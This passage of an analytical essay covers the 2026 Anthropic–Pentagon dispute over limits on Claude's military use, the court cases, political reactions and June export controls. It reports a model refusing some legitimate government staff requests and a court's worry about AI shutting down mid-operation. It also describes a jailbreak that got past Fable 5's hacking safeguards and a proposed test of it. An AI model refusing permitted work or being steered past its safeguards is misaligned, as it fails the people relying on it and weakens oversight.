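Amodei thought the law on surveillance was out of date. Officials can buy commercial records of where Americans go and which websites they visit, often without needing a warrant. An AI model might be able to combine millions of these records into a profile of everyone in a city, which no team of analysts could do, and doing so might be legal. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control them. He did not oppose them in principle, and said in a public statement on 26 February that fully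 autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense and that Anthropic had offered to help the department make them more reliable.

The department said it had no interest in either prohibited use, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. However, "lawful" was a weaker limit than Anthropic's, especially for weapons, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

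Michael later described two incidents that had worried him. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions. But the complaint had some substance, because having to telephone a supplier during an attack is a real problem for an officer. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The court record does not show what the executive was worried about. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to what the department had done.

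### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. During the pandemic, administrations of both parties used it to obtain medical supplies. It was unclear whether the Act could force a company to sell a product on terms it had never offered, or to retrain an AI model. No court had to decide, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act.

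As Amodei pointed out, the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that Anthropic was a danger to it. Although a supplier can be both indispensable and untrustworthy, it makes little sense to force a company to supply your military if you really suspect it will sabotage the product.

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as Defense would have six months to phase it out. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if they did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation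 on X and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What the designation did

Hegseth's announcement went far beyond his legal powers. The law he relied on, 10 USC 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains had left military computers open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence, to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

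Suppose a company makes targeting software for the army and booking software for hotels, and uses Claude in both. Under the statute, Hegseth could keep Claude out of the targeting software. Under his post on X, the company would also have had to remove Claude from the hotel software or stop working for the military. Amazon and Google are military contractors that invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so Anthropic might not have survived if they had followed the post literally.

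The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's ban and covered only national security systems. Government lawyers later narrowed it further. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told them not to. The lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his wider ban, but the government never withdrew it.

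Michael gave the department's reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

### OpenAI's agreement

On the night of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Altman said the agreement respected the two limits Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI added a third, against leaving high-stakes decisions about people to automated systems.

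But OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and the excerpts it published mostly tied its limits to existing rules. For example, its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. If the department relaxed its policy, OpenAI's limit would relax too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. OpenAI also relied on practical safeguards. It would run the models only in the cloud, so nobody could install them on a drone, and it would keep its own safety filters and have staff with security clearances oversee the work.

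Amodei called OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published on 4 March, and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He soon apologised for the tone. Altman had meanwhile admitted that the hurried deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the department had agreed to stronger wording. The new terms barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) unless the two sides signed a further agreement. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so outsiders cannot compare the two companies' terms exactly. But the department accepted at least some written limits from OpenAI, which suggests that it objected to more than a supplier setting conditions.

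### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated the company under two laws. The second was 41 USC 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that this was a separate power and needed a separate case.

| Measure | Whom it restricted | Position in late November 2026 |
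|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies | Lin has blocked agencies from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's post on X | Every company doing business with the military | Lin has struck it down |
| Designation under 10 USC 3252 | Suppliers of national security systems | Lin has struck it down |
| Designation under 41 USC 4713 | The Defense Department and its contractors | The D.C. Circuit has upheld it, and Anthropic wants a rehearing |

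Lin temporarily blocked the first three measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract.

Her strongest evidence came from the government. In his memo, Michael partly blamed the increased risk on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked with the company for about two years under the same restrictions without recording any supply-chain concern. In April, while the government was defending the designation, the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires. Under the department's rules, its intelligence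 chief is responsible for the risk assessment, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with the company.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that several agencies that had only begun to comply had not taken final action. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another supplier.

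The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. The United States had begun bombing Iran on 28 February. Anthropic's supporters in the case included the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Samuel Hammond's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation.

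At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026) reports that in early June the Pentagon instead reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

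On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused to give up its restrictions, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

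The two courts applied different laws. The statute Lin considered requires an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. This helps explain why the courts could disagree about what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not why they reached opposite conclusions about retaliation in the same dispute.

Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model that the military had already installed, but a model can still refuse a task because of its training. This happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The danger is real, but it applies to every company's models, and the department tests each new version of Claude before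 using it. It is a much better reason to test carefully or buy another product than to treat the supplier as a possible saboteur.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and thinks a rehearing is likely. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling prevents it from imposing the wider boycott.

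### Why the dispute concerned Rationalists

The dispute got attention on LessWrong because many Rationalists knew people at Anthropic, and some had helped the company get started. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to Yudkowsky's institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested, as did Bankman-Fried's FTX the following year. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

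Money was also at stake. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and a good deal of it could go to effective altruist causes.

These ties were more with effective altruism than with the Rationalist community, and they did not guarantee support. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the kind of AI that Anthropic is trying to build, and many people who share his fears think the company has made the AI race more dangerous. They could disapprove of Anthropic and still care about the dispute, because it raised the question of whether a developer may limit how a government uses a powerful model.

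In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism". The company did have ties to the movement, but a civil libertarian with no such ties could have insisted on the same two limits.

Trump's description of Anthropic as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" was less accurate. The company had allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, and Amodei said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Rationalists who had complained about wokeness for years now saw the president use the word against people they knew because of a disagreement about weapons and surveillance.

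## How did military use of AI become a test of loyalty?

The dispute was about who may limit how the military uses a product it has bought, and what the government may do to a supplier that insists on limits. Almost nobody involved thought the armed forces should do without AI. Anthropic had been selling Claude to them for more than a year, and its Rationalist defenders mostly accepted that. Each side soon treated people's positions on the dispute as a test of character. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz went through clause by clause in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "betrayal" and looked forward to "a better and more patriotic service". Palmer Luckey of Anduril asked whether people believed in democracy. Rationalists asked who in the industry would condemn an attempt to ruin an American company over a contract.

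### The case for elected officials

Luckey made the fullest case for the government of anyone on the Tech Right. On X, he asked whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military, in a post that Ben Thompson quotes at length in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. His main argument is that someone has to interpret the limits in a contract. A ban on targeting innocent civilians might sound harmless, but somebody has to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Limits on autonomous weapons raise harder questions. If a supplier allows them only for defense, a ship's guns could shoot down a missile by themselves, but perhaps not if the ship was taking part in an attack. Luckey also asks about a carrier group parked off the coast of a country that considers it a threat. Putting the limits in a contract gives the supplier a say in all of these decisions,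 and voters who dislike the answers can't remove Amodei as they could a president.

In an interview with Axios, *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey also argued that if every supplier may write its own rules, officers will have to check each operation and tool against five companies' versions of what is allowed. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, made a similar case in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic and the DoW*. Lewin wrote that elected and appointed leaders must have exclusive control of technology embedded in the military, and that the Pentagon cannot trust a system a company can switch off at any moment.

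These arguments justify setting standard terms for every supplier and buying only from companies that accept them, but some of the details fit Anthropic poorly. Lin found that the company could not switch off a model the military had installed. OpenAI, which the Pentagon turned to instead, provides its models only through the cloud and could cut off access, so Lewin's objection applies better to OpenAI. The Pentagon also already accepts conditions from suppliers. A participant in *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 23, 2026* (2026) gives the example of the land it leases for bases. Luckey's worry about a patchwork of rules was reasonable, but it was about the future. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, knew of no operation that Anthropic's limits had blocked or slowed. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz writes that nobody had claimed the military's version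 of Claude refused a request it should have accepted.

His argument also assumes that elected officials have made a decision. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully use AI to analyze data they have bought, as Amodei had said. According to the journalist Ross Andersen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, the talks ended because the Pentagon still wanted, on the final Friday, to use Claude on bulk data about Americans, which could include their search histories, movements and card payments. Emil Michael said the next day that the department did not spy on Americans' communications, even through commercial data, and that doing so would be illegal. If that was true, a ban on this use of Claude would have restricted the department very little.

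Congress passed the relevant laws before AI surveillance of this kind was possible, so it had never chosen to allow it. Where the law doesn't address a use, "all lawful uses" leaves the choice to Hegseth and his staff, who do at least answer to an elected president. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that even existing law would restrain them. After the Supreme Court's belated ruling on Trump's tariffs, "lawful" seemed to mean little more than not yet blocked by a judge.

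Thompson agrees with Luckey about democracy but admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance, and he thinks the remedy is new laws. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) and Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* reach the same conclusion with much less sympathy for the Pentagon. They are probably right, but Congress was not going to pass a surveillance law before the deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday.

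### Alexander's reply

Alexander wrote *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* after a day of arguing on Twitter, before Hegseth had carried out any of his threats. He called himself "a sensible moderate on the killbot issue". He expected the military to get autonomous weapons eventually and doubted they would make things much worse in a world where AI already had access to every computer on the internet. Mass surveillance of Americans worried him more, and he thought the country should at least have a chance to think it over.

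Most of the essay is about contracts. The Pentagon had signed an agreement that contained limits, and it was now trying to change the terms. Alexander accepted that an army might reasonably refuse to fight under restrictions, but he argued that it should then not sign contracts that impose them. The Pentagon could cancel this one, pay whatever it owed, and buy from OpenAI or Google. He had heard that connecting another company's model to classified systems would be annoying, but he thought Hegseth should put up with that. He also argued that if the government can destroy a company because a negotiation went badly, it can do the same to any company it dislikes.

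Alexander even preferred the Defense Production Act to the supply-chain designation. To use the Act, officials would have to publicly force unwilling scientists to work on surveillance, and take the blame for it. He called this the system working as intended. He thought that if the Pentagon found a law that really compelled Anthropic to help, the company should either obey it or accept the punishment. He does not deny that an elected government may sometimes coerce a company, but he wants it to do so openly, under a law that fits the purpose.

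Alexander's answer to "all lawful uses" is weaker. He argues that the Pentagon has ignored the law under Hegseth, and that secrecy would prevent Anthropic from challenging an illegal order in court. But secrecy would also hide a breach of contract. Alexander raises this problem in a footnote, asking what would stop the Pentagon from promising not to order mass surveillance and then ordering it anyway. He isn't sure, but he guesses that Anthropic would refuse and that the Pentagon would find it hard to sue over classified work. However, the military already had Claude installed and Anthropic could not see how the military was using it, so the company might never have had the chance to refuse. A conscientious officer could still cite a written limit when objecting to an order.

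Alexander also defended Anthropic because he likes the company. He considers it the most safety-conscious AI company and expects it to do much of the research that might keep superhuman AI under control. Anthropic had recently published work that played down the danger of AI systems scheming for power, and he had been unsure whether this was its honest opinion or an excuse to drop expensive safety work. He thought honesty was more likely after the company risked its profits in this dispute. "This isn't the hill I would have chosen to die on," he wrote, but he was glad the company was willing to take a stand on something.

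### Hypocrisy, naivety and democracy

Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. In an episode recorded on 25 March, Wiblin (2026) answered three charges against Anthropic's defenders.

Andreessen complained on Twitter that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who had called for more oversight for years, replied that it matters what the government does with its control. Someone can support a law that lets the fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to reopen them.

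Wiblin is clearly right. California's SB 1047 would have applied the same published rules to every large developer, while Hegseth singled out one company during a negotiation. But Andreessen can also use this distinction in his defense, since a person can consistently want few rules for AI companies and full government control of the army. Still, anyone who had feared that Biden's officials would stifle AI startups had reason to worry when Hegseth used a post on X to try to cut one off from its business partners.

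Wiblin considered Thompson's essay the most influential version of the naivety charge. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. He argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. He concluded that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, Anthropic must either accept a subservient position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson said he did not want Anthropic destroyed, but he thought that people with guns would not tolerate a rival power.

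Wiblin objects that Thompson moves from predicting how powerful people behave to telling everyone else to accept it. He also doubts that fear of a rival power explains what Hegseth did. A government with that fear would probably restrain the whole industry, ask Congress for new powers, and worry about designs leaking to China. The government instead punished one company and offered contracts to its competitors.

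The point about the government's behaviour is convincing, but Rationalists cannot easily dismiss Thompson's premise, because they have said for twenty years that AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky would agree that no government should let a private company own AI that dangerous, but he concludes that nobody should build it.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic was foolish to resist. Wiblin expected the company to win an early court order, and it did the next day. The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon in September made resistance look riskier. But Thompson also framed the choice too starkly as submission or collapse, since Anthropic had done neither nine months after the ultimatum.

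Wiblin partly concedes Luckey's charge that companies act undemocratically when they restrict military use of their AI. He grants that generals would find it simpler if their suppliers' moral qualms never constrained them, and he thinks this could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract. But a far-sighted defense secretary, he adds, might welcome limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a YouGov poll for The Economist in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. His main reply is that Luckey confuses citizens' democratic control of their government with an obligation on each citizen to do whatever it asks.

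Mowshowitz shared the worry that people were redefining democracy as "everyone does whatever the government says". He recommended a 2023 essay in which Alexander warned that bad definitions of democracy shade into totalitarianism.

Luckey shows that officials should decide what the army does, but not that any particular company has to help. A printer who refuses to make recruiting posters does not control the army as long as the army can find another printer, and the Pentagon could find another AI company. The poll is Wiblin's weakest evidence, because public support for limits is a good reason for Congress to pass some but does not give Amodei authority to impose them.

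Luckey went further in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), saying that anyone who thinks a defense company should be more selective about its customers than the law requires really wants a "corporatocracy". Taken literally, this would make it undemocratic for an arms maker to turn down any customer the government permits. Luckey is right that companies should obey government bans on sales, but forcing a company to sell is much more intrusive than forbidding it to.

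### What each side expected of its friends

The administration seemed to want deference at least as much as it wanted contract terms. In *AI vs. the pentagon*, Jasmine Sun argues that Hegseth made a spectacle of punishing Anthropic to frighten everyone else, and that it hardly mattered whether the courts later overruled him. She contrasts Amodei, who publicised the government's threats, with Altman, who visited Mar-a-Lago, praised the department's respect for safety, and got a contract with written limits.

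Luckey defended the Pentagon and said he would have treated Anthropic more harshly than Hegseth did, but he also offered some support for this reading. He told Axios that somebody could probably have obtained equivalent policies by "talking about it in exactly the right way" and not annoying the wrong people. If a more tactful executive could have obtained the same limits, they can hardly have been incompatible with democracy.

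Others on the Tech Right were less interested in principles. According to Mowshowitz, Musk attacked Anthropic much more often in the weeks before the ultimatum, and accused its staff of hating Western civilisation. Unnamed sources told Mowshowitz that Musk had also urged the Pentagon to coerce or disrupt the company. The investor Keith Rabois called Anthropic a fraud during the negotiations, according to a Financial Times report that El Cronista carried in Spanish. In Read's account, Amodei's support for Harris and his company's liberal staff were enough for Joe Lonsdale and Musk to see him as a dangerous leftist.

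Rationalists asked for less than loyalty to Anthropic. Mowshowitz called Trump's order to stop using Claude "a perfectly reasonable solution" and appealed to him to restrain Hegseth. He praised Altman for repeatedly opposing the designation, although he thought the published language in OpenAI's contract offered almost no protection. Sacks had spent much of the previous year attacking Anthropic, but Mowshowitz gave him credit for being "conspicuously and virtuously silent" during the crisis. He expected more of OpenAI's staff, telling them to examine the contract and decide whether they wanted to be part of what was happening. He also said that OpenAI must not go along if the Pentagon used the deal to finish off Anthropic.

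A person could therefore support Trump, compete with Anthropic or make weapons and still pass Mowshowitz's test. People failed it by defending the punishment, or by attacking its victim while it was happening.

Read, who treats Alexander's exchange with Katherine Boyle as the symbol of the split, noticed a change in Alexander's manner. So did the opening post in the *Culture War Roundup* thread, which described him as "mild-mannered to a fault" and reluctant to enter politics, but now losing his temper on Twitter. The poster agreed with him. But Alexander suggested there were few people to be angry with, calling the number of Hegseth's defenders "thankfully small".

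Under pressure to take sides, many effective altruists and people close to them became less and less critical of Anthropic, according to a commenter under Wiblin's episode on the EA Forum. The commenter knew nobody in the community who supported the government, but thought people were backing Anthropic because the government was so obviously in the wrong, which was a poor reason to trust a company building very powerful AI.

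### People who crossed the line

Some of the most damaging criticism of Hegseth came from people who had worked for Trump or argued for him. Ball, who had left the administration the year before, called Lewin's principle "entirely defensible" and thought the Pentagon should enforce it by proudly declining to buy from Anthropic and explaining why. He called what Hegseth did instead attempted corporate murder. He also warned against equating democratic control of AI with government control.

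The Foundation for American Innovation, which the Financial Times describes as close to the Tech Right, helped organise a court brief supporting Anthropic. The newspaper called it the first brief against the administration from a group whose members had worked with it and promoted its AI agenda. Tim Hwang, the foundation's general counsel, said it was hard to imagine AI growing as a business, or even as a scientific project, if the state could kill a company in this way. In an open letter on the foundation's website, leaders in national security, business and technology called the designation "a category error" and argued that the power to designate companies exists to keep out those beholden to Beijing or Moscow.

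Samuel Hammond, who works at the foundation and had made a case for Trump in 2024, mocked one of the Pentagon's favourite examples. According to a Bloomberg report that Read quotes, a defense official had asked Amodei in December what would happen if a nuclear missile were 90 seconds away and Claude's safeguards prevented it from triggering a response. Officials took his answer to be "Call me." Michael later replaced the missile with a swarm of drones. Hammond asked him to describe a situation in which a language model would stop anyone from shooting down a drone swarm, since automated targeting systems already exist. Mowshowitz, whose source denied that Amodei said anything of the kind, added that a language model is too slow and imprecise for the job, and that changing the contract would not make it fire if it refused.

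Much of the industry joined in. Microsoft and trade groups representing Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the government to relent or the courts to intervene. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that signed a brief, said that people in technology still disagreed about who should control autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance but largely agreed that the retaliation was excessive.

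Even the Tech Right was divided. Alex Karp of Palantir has said the technology should never be used for domestic surveillance. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in Anthropic in February, days before the dispute became public. The Financial Times describes Luckey, Rabois and the Andreessen Horowitz partners who criticised Amodei as a minority in the industry. Rationalists broke more with these people and Musk than with Trump's supporters in technology as a whole.

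Some opinion moved the other way on The Motte, the forum that hosted the *Culture War Roundup*. The forum descends from a discussion thread among Slate Star Codex readers and has more right-wing members than LessWrong. One participant, who had once suffered badly when a fuel supplier lost interest in a contract, pointed out that people could die if a company cut off translation software they were depending on in the air. He also thought that individual Anthropic employees might invent a violation to embarrass Republicans, and that a Californian court might side with them. Another thought that both Anthropic and the Pentagon had overstepped, the Pentagon more seriously. A third sarcastically looked forward to a President Newsom declaring Palantir and Anduril supply-chain risks. Most of the doubters in the thread defended the Pentagon's right to reject Anthropic's terms, but several of them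 still thought the designation went much too far.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, held a similar view. He thought defense policy should not be set in contracts with private companies. But he also thought Anthropic should be free to decline any contract, and that punishing it beyond ending the deal was unacceptable. Mowshowitz disagreed with him about the contracts but did not treat him as an enemy.

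### The staff letters

More than 500 Google employees and 90 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*. They accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and asked their executives to refuse mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Financial Times also saw a letter in which groups representing thousands of technology workers urged the workers' employers to reject contracts without Anthropic's limits. In March, staff from Google and OpenAI, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, warned that the designation could discourage open debate about the risks of AI.

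Read believes that pressure from staff pushed Altman to announce the same limits as Anthropic. The timing is consistent with this, since Altman sent his memo to staff on the evening before the deadline, while employees across the industry were organising. The next night, however, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", so the staff got a public commitment and some contract language, but not the firm refusal the petition had asked for.

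*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) defended the deal from inside OpenAI. It called Anthropic's possible designation "terrible", but saw the contract as a chance to start tracking AI surveillance as a risk, as companies already do with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It argued that the safeguards OpenAI built would matter more than the contract's wording.

The letters are weak evidence about Rationalists in particular, since nobody knows how many signatories belonged to the community, and 500 people are a tiny fraction of Google's staff. But they show that the Rationalists' position was ordinary among AI workers. They may also help explain Luckey's alarm. According to Read, Luckey and Thiel constantly bring up the 2018 protests at Google, after which the company gave up a Pentagon contract. The 2026 petitioners asked for much less, but someone who remembered 2018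 could have seen their two modest limits as the start of another boycott.

### Rival explanations

The journalist Jack Poulson, who left Google over its plans for a censored search engine in China, suspects that Anthropic's stand was marketing. He told The American Conservative for its article *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* that the feud allowed the company to pose as part of the resistance to Trump, and its employees to "feel welcome in liberal circles". He said the company was courting spy agencies at the same time. According to a leaked booklet he had found, Anthropic representatives attended a closed meeting with senior CIA officials in 2023. The article also reports that military planners were using Claude, inside Palantir's Maven system, to draw up lists of targets in Iran.

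Anthropic certainly benefited from its stand. Its app passed ChatGPT in downloads in March, and an executive at a rival laboratory told the Financial Times that customers had rewarded the company. But this is weak evidence that Anthropic planned to benefit, especially since it had reason to fear losing billions of dollars. Poulson's discoveries fit Anthropic's stated position that it would help the military and intelligence agencies with nearly everything except two uses. They are better evidence against the belief that the company was pacifist. Sun, who sided with Anthropic against Hegseth, also noticed that its objection to mass surveillance seemed to cover only Americans.

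Read first points to competition for contracts, calling the Tech Right's contempt for Anthropic "first and foremost financial". Musk's xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems in the week of the ultimatum. Read also suspects that Palantir feared for its future if the military could buy directly from Anthropic, and a Palantir executive reported Anthropic's question about the Venezuela raid to the Pentagon. Competition may explain Musk's behaviour, but it explains Palantir's less well, because Palantir was using Claude in its own products and stood to lose it. OpenAI gained the most immediate business and still opposed the designation. Competition also doesn't explain the anger of bloggers like Alexander and Mowshowitz, who were not bidding for contracts.

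Party politics explains more of what the government did. Read recalls that Anthropic executives had spoken out in January after federal agents killed a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. One of them, Chris Olah, had an embarrassing public row with Katie Miller, who is close to Musk and married to Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. By contrast, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had given $25 million to Trump's political committee. The Pentagon then accepted written limits from OpenAI, and Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for its speech. But party politics does not explain why Rationalists broke with their right-wing friends at this point, since most of them had opposed Trump in 2024 without cutting off everyone who voted for him.

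Read's third explanation is a disagreement about what AI is. He writes that people at Anthropic "think Claude is alive", or at least alive enough to deserve an interview before it is retired. Alexander guessed that the company had tried to teach Claude to be good, and that retraining it to kill would be like beating a well-raised son until he agreed to murder innocent people. Musk, by contrast, cares much more about whether a superintelligence is woke. Many Rationalists believe that early AI systems shape later ones. If they are right, the change the Pentagon was asking for in Claude's character in 2026 could affect everybody's future.

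This probably made the quarrel more intense, but Alexander called his guess speculative, and Amodei publicly gave other reasons. Claude was already helping to choose targets with Anthropic's permission, and Amodei had offered to help make autonomous weapons reliable, so Read's summary of the wedge issue as whether to "force Claude to kill someone" does not describe the dispute very well. The Rationalists who discussed the dispute wrote far more about surveillance, and about the government's power to ruin a company for refusing, than about killing. Ball and Hammond's think tank gave the same warning about the government's power without relying on a theory about Claude's character.

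## Did the break last, and whom did Rationalists side with instead?

Rationalists stayed on bad terms with two of the Tech Right's leading investors, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, for the rest of 2026. Musk moved closer to the Rationalists in September, when he endorsed Amodei's call to slow AI development. Rationalists did not side with another faction instead. People who wanted to restrain AI worked with both Trump-supporting populists and socialists, and several kept criticising Anthropic. This evidence covers only their associations and the causes they supported in public. Nobody has published figures on how their opinions or votes changed after February.

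### The June export controls

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House that people could get round the safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request for feedback, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon Anthropic received a Commerce Department order putting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Foreign nationals could not use either model, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no way to check its customers' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone.

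The officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic said this one had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

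In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz suggested a way to settle the question. Testers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but two weaker models, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would attack the software with the jailbroken Fable, and others would use the weaker models. If the person with Fable did no better than the others, the jailbreak had not released any of Mythos's special abilities.

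Sacks, who had recently left his White House post, gave the administration's side on X, writing that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and had acted reluctantly after he refused. He denied any link with the Pentagon dispute and said he expected Fable to return once Anthropic fixed the problem. Eight months earlier, Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering; now he accused it of taking a danger too lightly. Someone could believe both if he thought Anthropic exaggerated distant dangers and neglected immediate ones. But in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, Mowshowitz wrote that Sacks usually sided against safety when it conflicted with selling a product, "except when it hurts Anthropic". He still thought the statement was about as good as anyone could hope for from Sacks, because it offered a way out.

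He was much harsher about Andreessen. Dean Ball, the former Trump official who had condemned Hegseth in February, asked Andreessen to say plainly whether he supported export controls on AI models. In Ball's account, Andreessen considered them "based" (admirably bold), although he had called a milder Biden-era rule an existential threat to American AI. That rule only required developers to tell the government about their safety practices. Ball suspected him of enjoying the misfortune of a company he hated and had failed to invest in early. Andreessen may have been joking, since Coinlive describes an ironic post of his from around then that imagined AI regulators of an earlier age banning horse-drawn carriages. Mowshowitz called Andreessen's attitude nihilism.

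Some opponents of AI regulation reacted differently. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, called the order "truly outrageous," although he expected many people to think that Anthropic had brought it on itself by asking for regulation. He also asked how the government planned to check the identity of everyone who used a model. Mowshowitz, who disagrees strongly with Thierer about AI policy, singled him out for praise. In 2023, Mowshowitz had wanted this kind of relationship with pro-technology libertarians, and he evidently still had it with some of them.

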